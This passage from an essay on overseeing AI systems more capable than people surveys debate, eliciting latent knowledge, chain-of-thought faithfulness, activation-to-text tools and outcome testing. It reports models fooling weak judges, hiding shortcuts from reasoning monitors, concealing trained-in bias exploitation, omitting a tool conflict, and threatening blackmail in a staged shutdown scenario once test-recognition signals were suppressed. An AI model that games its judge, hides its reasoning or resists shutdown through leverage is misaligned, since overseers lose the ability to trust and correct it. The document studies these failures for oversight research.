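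Debate may not suit the weakest judges. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), these judges did 6.3% better on average when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated. Stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with the cooperative method. Cooperation also loses the protection of having one adviser with a reason to expose the other.

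A judge also has to stay reliable during training, because a model rewarded by a weak judge can learn to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic trained to expose errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the weak judge alone and the answer key.

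In early runs, the judge was biased towards longer text, so the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its criticisms. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers take measures like this.

Accurate judging would not be enough to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four other things a safety argument would need to show: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the system will stay honest once in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. The experiments described here mainly concern the link between winning debates and honesty.

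### Whether checking is easier than producing

All these methods depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. Christiano has long argued that they usually are. People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have found, as with the factors of 8,633, and he thinks the same holds for most research. The central claim of the 2018 debate paper is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The Deception Chess player's experience is a small piece of evidence for Christiano's view.

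John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP can't show that checking is easy in general. He also points to consumer products, such as single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the rest of the home. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and rate it highly. They could measure the lost cooling, but they don't know about it.

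In a chess tree, a debater can show that a move is bad with one good reply at each turn, but showing that it is good requires dealing with every reply. Reporting a fault in a design is like the first task, and an overseer who has to declare the whole design safe faces the second. Debate turns the second task into the first by having an opponent look for a fault. This works if the opponent is good enough to find one and the judge can recognize it. Elasky and colleagues note earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics, so it isn't obvious which ability will grow faster.

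Even an easier check can take too long for a person to do. With ideal pruning, confirming the bishop move means judging about 26 million times fewer positions than in the full ten-ply tree, but it would still take one person 33 years.

Chess would be a good place to test the disagreement. An engine would recommend its best move in some positions and a subtly bad one in others, and a second engine would argue against each recommendation. Strong players would judge the recommendations and also choose moves unaided in similar positions. Half of the positions should be tactical and half quiet. If Christiano is right about chess, players should judge much better than they choose in both kinds of position. If most of that advantage disappears in quiet positions, where a line seldom ends in anything a player can count, checking is easier mainly when the reasons are already in terms that people understand.

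## Oversight when the reasons are not in human terms

Suppose KataGo prefers a quiet move because of a concept that no human player has. More time or a debate would not give an overseer that concept. The overseer could instead ask the system for its reasons, read the reasoning it writes, translate its activations into words, learn new words for its concepts, or look only at its results.

### Asking the system what it knows

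In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why asking an AI system what it knows may fail. In their example, a system operates the defenses of a vault that holds a diamond, and predicts what a camera inside will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine to a person, but the system's activations might contain the information that the diamond is gone, because the system had to model the theft to predict the video.

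The developers therefore train a "reporter", a network that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where people can tell which answers are correct. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator finds the activations that represent the diamond and puts their content into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

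The two give the same answers whenever people judge the case correctly, so they score equally in training on those cases. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when developers need the reporter. If some of the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it repeats them.

The problem probably gets worse as a system's concepts become less like ours, because translating unfamiliar concepts may be more complicated than predicting what a person would believe, which takes only a model of people. A chess engine trained to write commentary that grandmasters approve of could learn to mention king safety whenever a grandmaster would, regardless of what its evaluation depended on.

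Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many fixes, such as favoring simpler or faster reporters, and for each one they could describe a case where it would fail. But they were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that real systems will be human simulators.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can check it step by step, but this helps only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

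*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a small case in which a model's visible steps didn't show how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to run the calculation with a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude ran the tool, then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. By tracing the computation inside the network, the researchers found that Claude had worked out its answer while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool. The answer was right, but a user would have wrongly credited the tool for it.

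*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a more worrying example. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

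That policy removes one reason for a model to leave things out, but it can't make the written reasoning complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down how. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A system is monitorable, roughly as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term, to the extent that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

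None of this requires concepts that only machines have. Working out 491 is ordinary arithmetic, and a shortcut is easy to describe. Written reasoning can therefore mislead an overseer even if a system's only advantage is speed.

### Rebuilding activations from a description

Researchers can also turn a language model's activations into text, instead of relying on what the model writes. Several earlier tools for this had to train on cases where researchers already knew what the activations contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder learns mainly by checking its own descriptions. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, describes one list of activations in a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the original activations from the description alone. Training rewards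 the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed.

If $h$ is the original list, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average list, the fraction of variance recovered is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Suppose guessing the average every time leaves a squared error of 0.50, and rebuilding from the description leaves 0.15. The description then recovers 70% of the variance. The tools in the study recovered between 60% and 80%.

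This score is attractive because nobody has to decide what the right description is, so the verbalizer, unlike the reporter in the vault example, isn't rewarded for agreeing with people. But the verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first train it on human-like guesses, which are summaries in which another Claude model imagines what a language model would be attending to in a passage. This first stage alone recovers 30–40% of the variance.

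The two networks could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader can't see. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Individual statements are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred across neighboring words were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure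 these errors by checking statements against the passage, but nobody can check a statement about what the model believes in the same way.

### What the descriptions have revealed

The best test so far used a model that researchers had trained to hide its behavior. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the programs that score language models in training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the root cause of its behavior.

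Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the model's training data. They would ask the model for a recipe, notice that it included chocolate, and find descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of the scoring programs. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The result depended on which layer was read. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network described particular biases but not their common cause.

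This is progress on eliciting latent knowledge, because the descriptions revealed something the model had learned to conceal. But the secret came from documents written in English, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method works for concepts that have no words.

The descriptions also helped reveal when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

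On one test, however, Claude wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions mentioned it. The 50 points usually missed the relevant sentence in a response of several thousand words or word fragments, and even descriptions taken right next to that sentence didn't mention the suspicion. An overseer therefore can't treat the absence of suspicion in the descriptions as evidence that a model suspects nothing.

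Describing every token (word or word fragment) in a transcript would take too much computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million more tokens.

### Reading words that a model might say

The Jacobian lens is a cheaper tool with a narrower output. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations $h$ would alter the activations in the final layer, now or later in the text, and average the result over 1,000 passages:

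$$J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}$$

Multiplying new activations by $J$, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output. If a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero and the lens misses the connection.

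In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, although neither the question nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. An overseer could read this unwritten step and confirm that the answer depended on it. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates*. It finds such steps more reliably, mainly by discarding groups of activations that give noisy readings.

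Patterns of this kind account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations at any layer. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then tried to change its choice. They split the pattern for each concept into the part that the lens could express, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

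This makes the autoencoder's score harder to interpret, because the score measures how much a description loses but not how important the loss is. If 7% of the variance can determine what a model reports, a description that recovers 70% of the variance could still miss the part that matters, or the missing 30% could be unimportant.

The lens has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss knowledge the model is using. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the patterns the lens reads. When asked for a famous author in that language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Claude used its knowledge of the language in both tasks, but the well-practiced skill of continuing the text didn't pass through anything the lens could read.

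A Go program's judgment of quiet positions may well be like that skill. If so, a lens would show the parts of a superhuman judgment that resemble deliberate reasoning and miss the practiced intuition behind it. Neither the lens nor the verbalizer transfers directly to KataGo or AlphaFold. A Jacobian lens on KataGo's network would list moves, and a verbalizer that started as a copy of that network couldn't write a sentence.

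Researchers could use language models to look for concepts that have no words. They would choose one set of problems on which a model beats the best experts and a similar set on which the experts match it, then compare how much of the variance in the model's activations can be recovered from verbal descriptions of them. If the descriptions recovered much less on the first set, the unrecovered part would be a good place to look for such concepts.

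### Useful tools, but not the main defense

In December 2026 Lindsey reported that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of explaining neural networks completely, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also reported that tools that translate activations into text are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

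The false details and missed suspicions support Lindsey's caution. The tools work well for generating hypotheses to test by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

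Simple probes need less compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it in real time. But someone had to name the behavior before building a probe for it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring systems rely on categories people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, and that these may cover only part of what drives a model's behavior.

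Some neural network activity may seem untranslatable only because the tools are poor or the network is awkwardly designed. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an older image classifier. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis, and it is a reason not to assume that every unexplained neuron represents a concept only machines have.

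### New words for machine concepts

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can only approximate a concept that has no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words to fill such gaps. They think a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

In their demonstrations, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People could use these words in ordinary requests.

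The demonstrations show that a person and a model can share a new word, but both words stood for qualities that people already understood. Teaching a person a concept that only the machine has is harder. Someone could isolate an unexplained feature in a chess-playing language model, attach a word to it, and use the word to collect examples for players to study, much as Schut and colleagues collected positions for grandmasters. If the players learned nothing from the examples, the word would still be a useful label for a monitor, but the overseer wouldn't learn the concept from it.

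*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and can't tell that from a list of influential pixels. Coining a word for an unfamiliar concept would help only if someone could also explain how the concept relates to disease.

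### Trusting the record

An overseer can also check the results without examining the reasons. This is how people came to trust chess engines, and laboratories test AlphaFold's predictions in the same way. Checking results works well when people can run many trials with little effort, when failures are easy to see and do little harm, and when future cases resemble past ones.

The number of trials depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For this to be as low as 5%,

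$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To be reasonably confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an overseer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A Go program can play that many games quickly. If each trial were an economic policy that took five years to show its effects, a government would probably have no more than 20 results. Even 20 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

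Delay also makes it hard to tell what caused a result, because many other things will have changed in the meantime. If a failure would be irreversible, the overseer can't use it to correct the system. Testing the action on a small scale helps only if the dangerous effect also appears at that scale.

A long record of success can be misleading, because a system may still fail against someone who looks for its weaknesses. KataGo's ordinary games never revealed its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones, which researchers found only by training another program to attack it.

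A system that recognizes tests creates a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Using the Jacobian lens, Anthropic found internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was reading the scenario. When researchers turned those patterns off, Claude threatened blackmail some of the time. Turning them off might also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, but the result suggests that Claude's good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. More tests of the same kind would have added little evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

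A system can have several advantages at once, so an overseer will usually need more than one of these methods:

| Source of the advantage | Oversight that fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and search | Check the steps, or use debate to find the one in dispute | Nobody can judge the step in dispute |
| Stored knowledge | Compare claims with sources and databases | The sources are wrong or too many to check |
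| New combinations of familiar ideas | Have specialists work through the argument, with a proof checker where possible | Decisions come before the specialists finish |
| Concepts people could learn | Use lessons, translated activations and new words, then test learners on new cases | Translations contain errors, or there are too many concepts to learn |
| Judgments nobody can follow | Check outcomes, and monitor internal patterns that have preceded failures | Failures are rare, delayed or irreversible |
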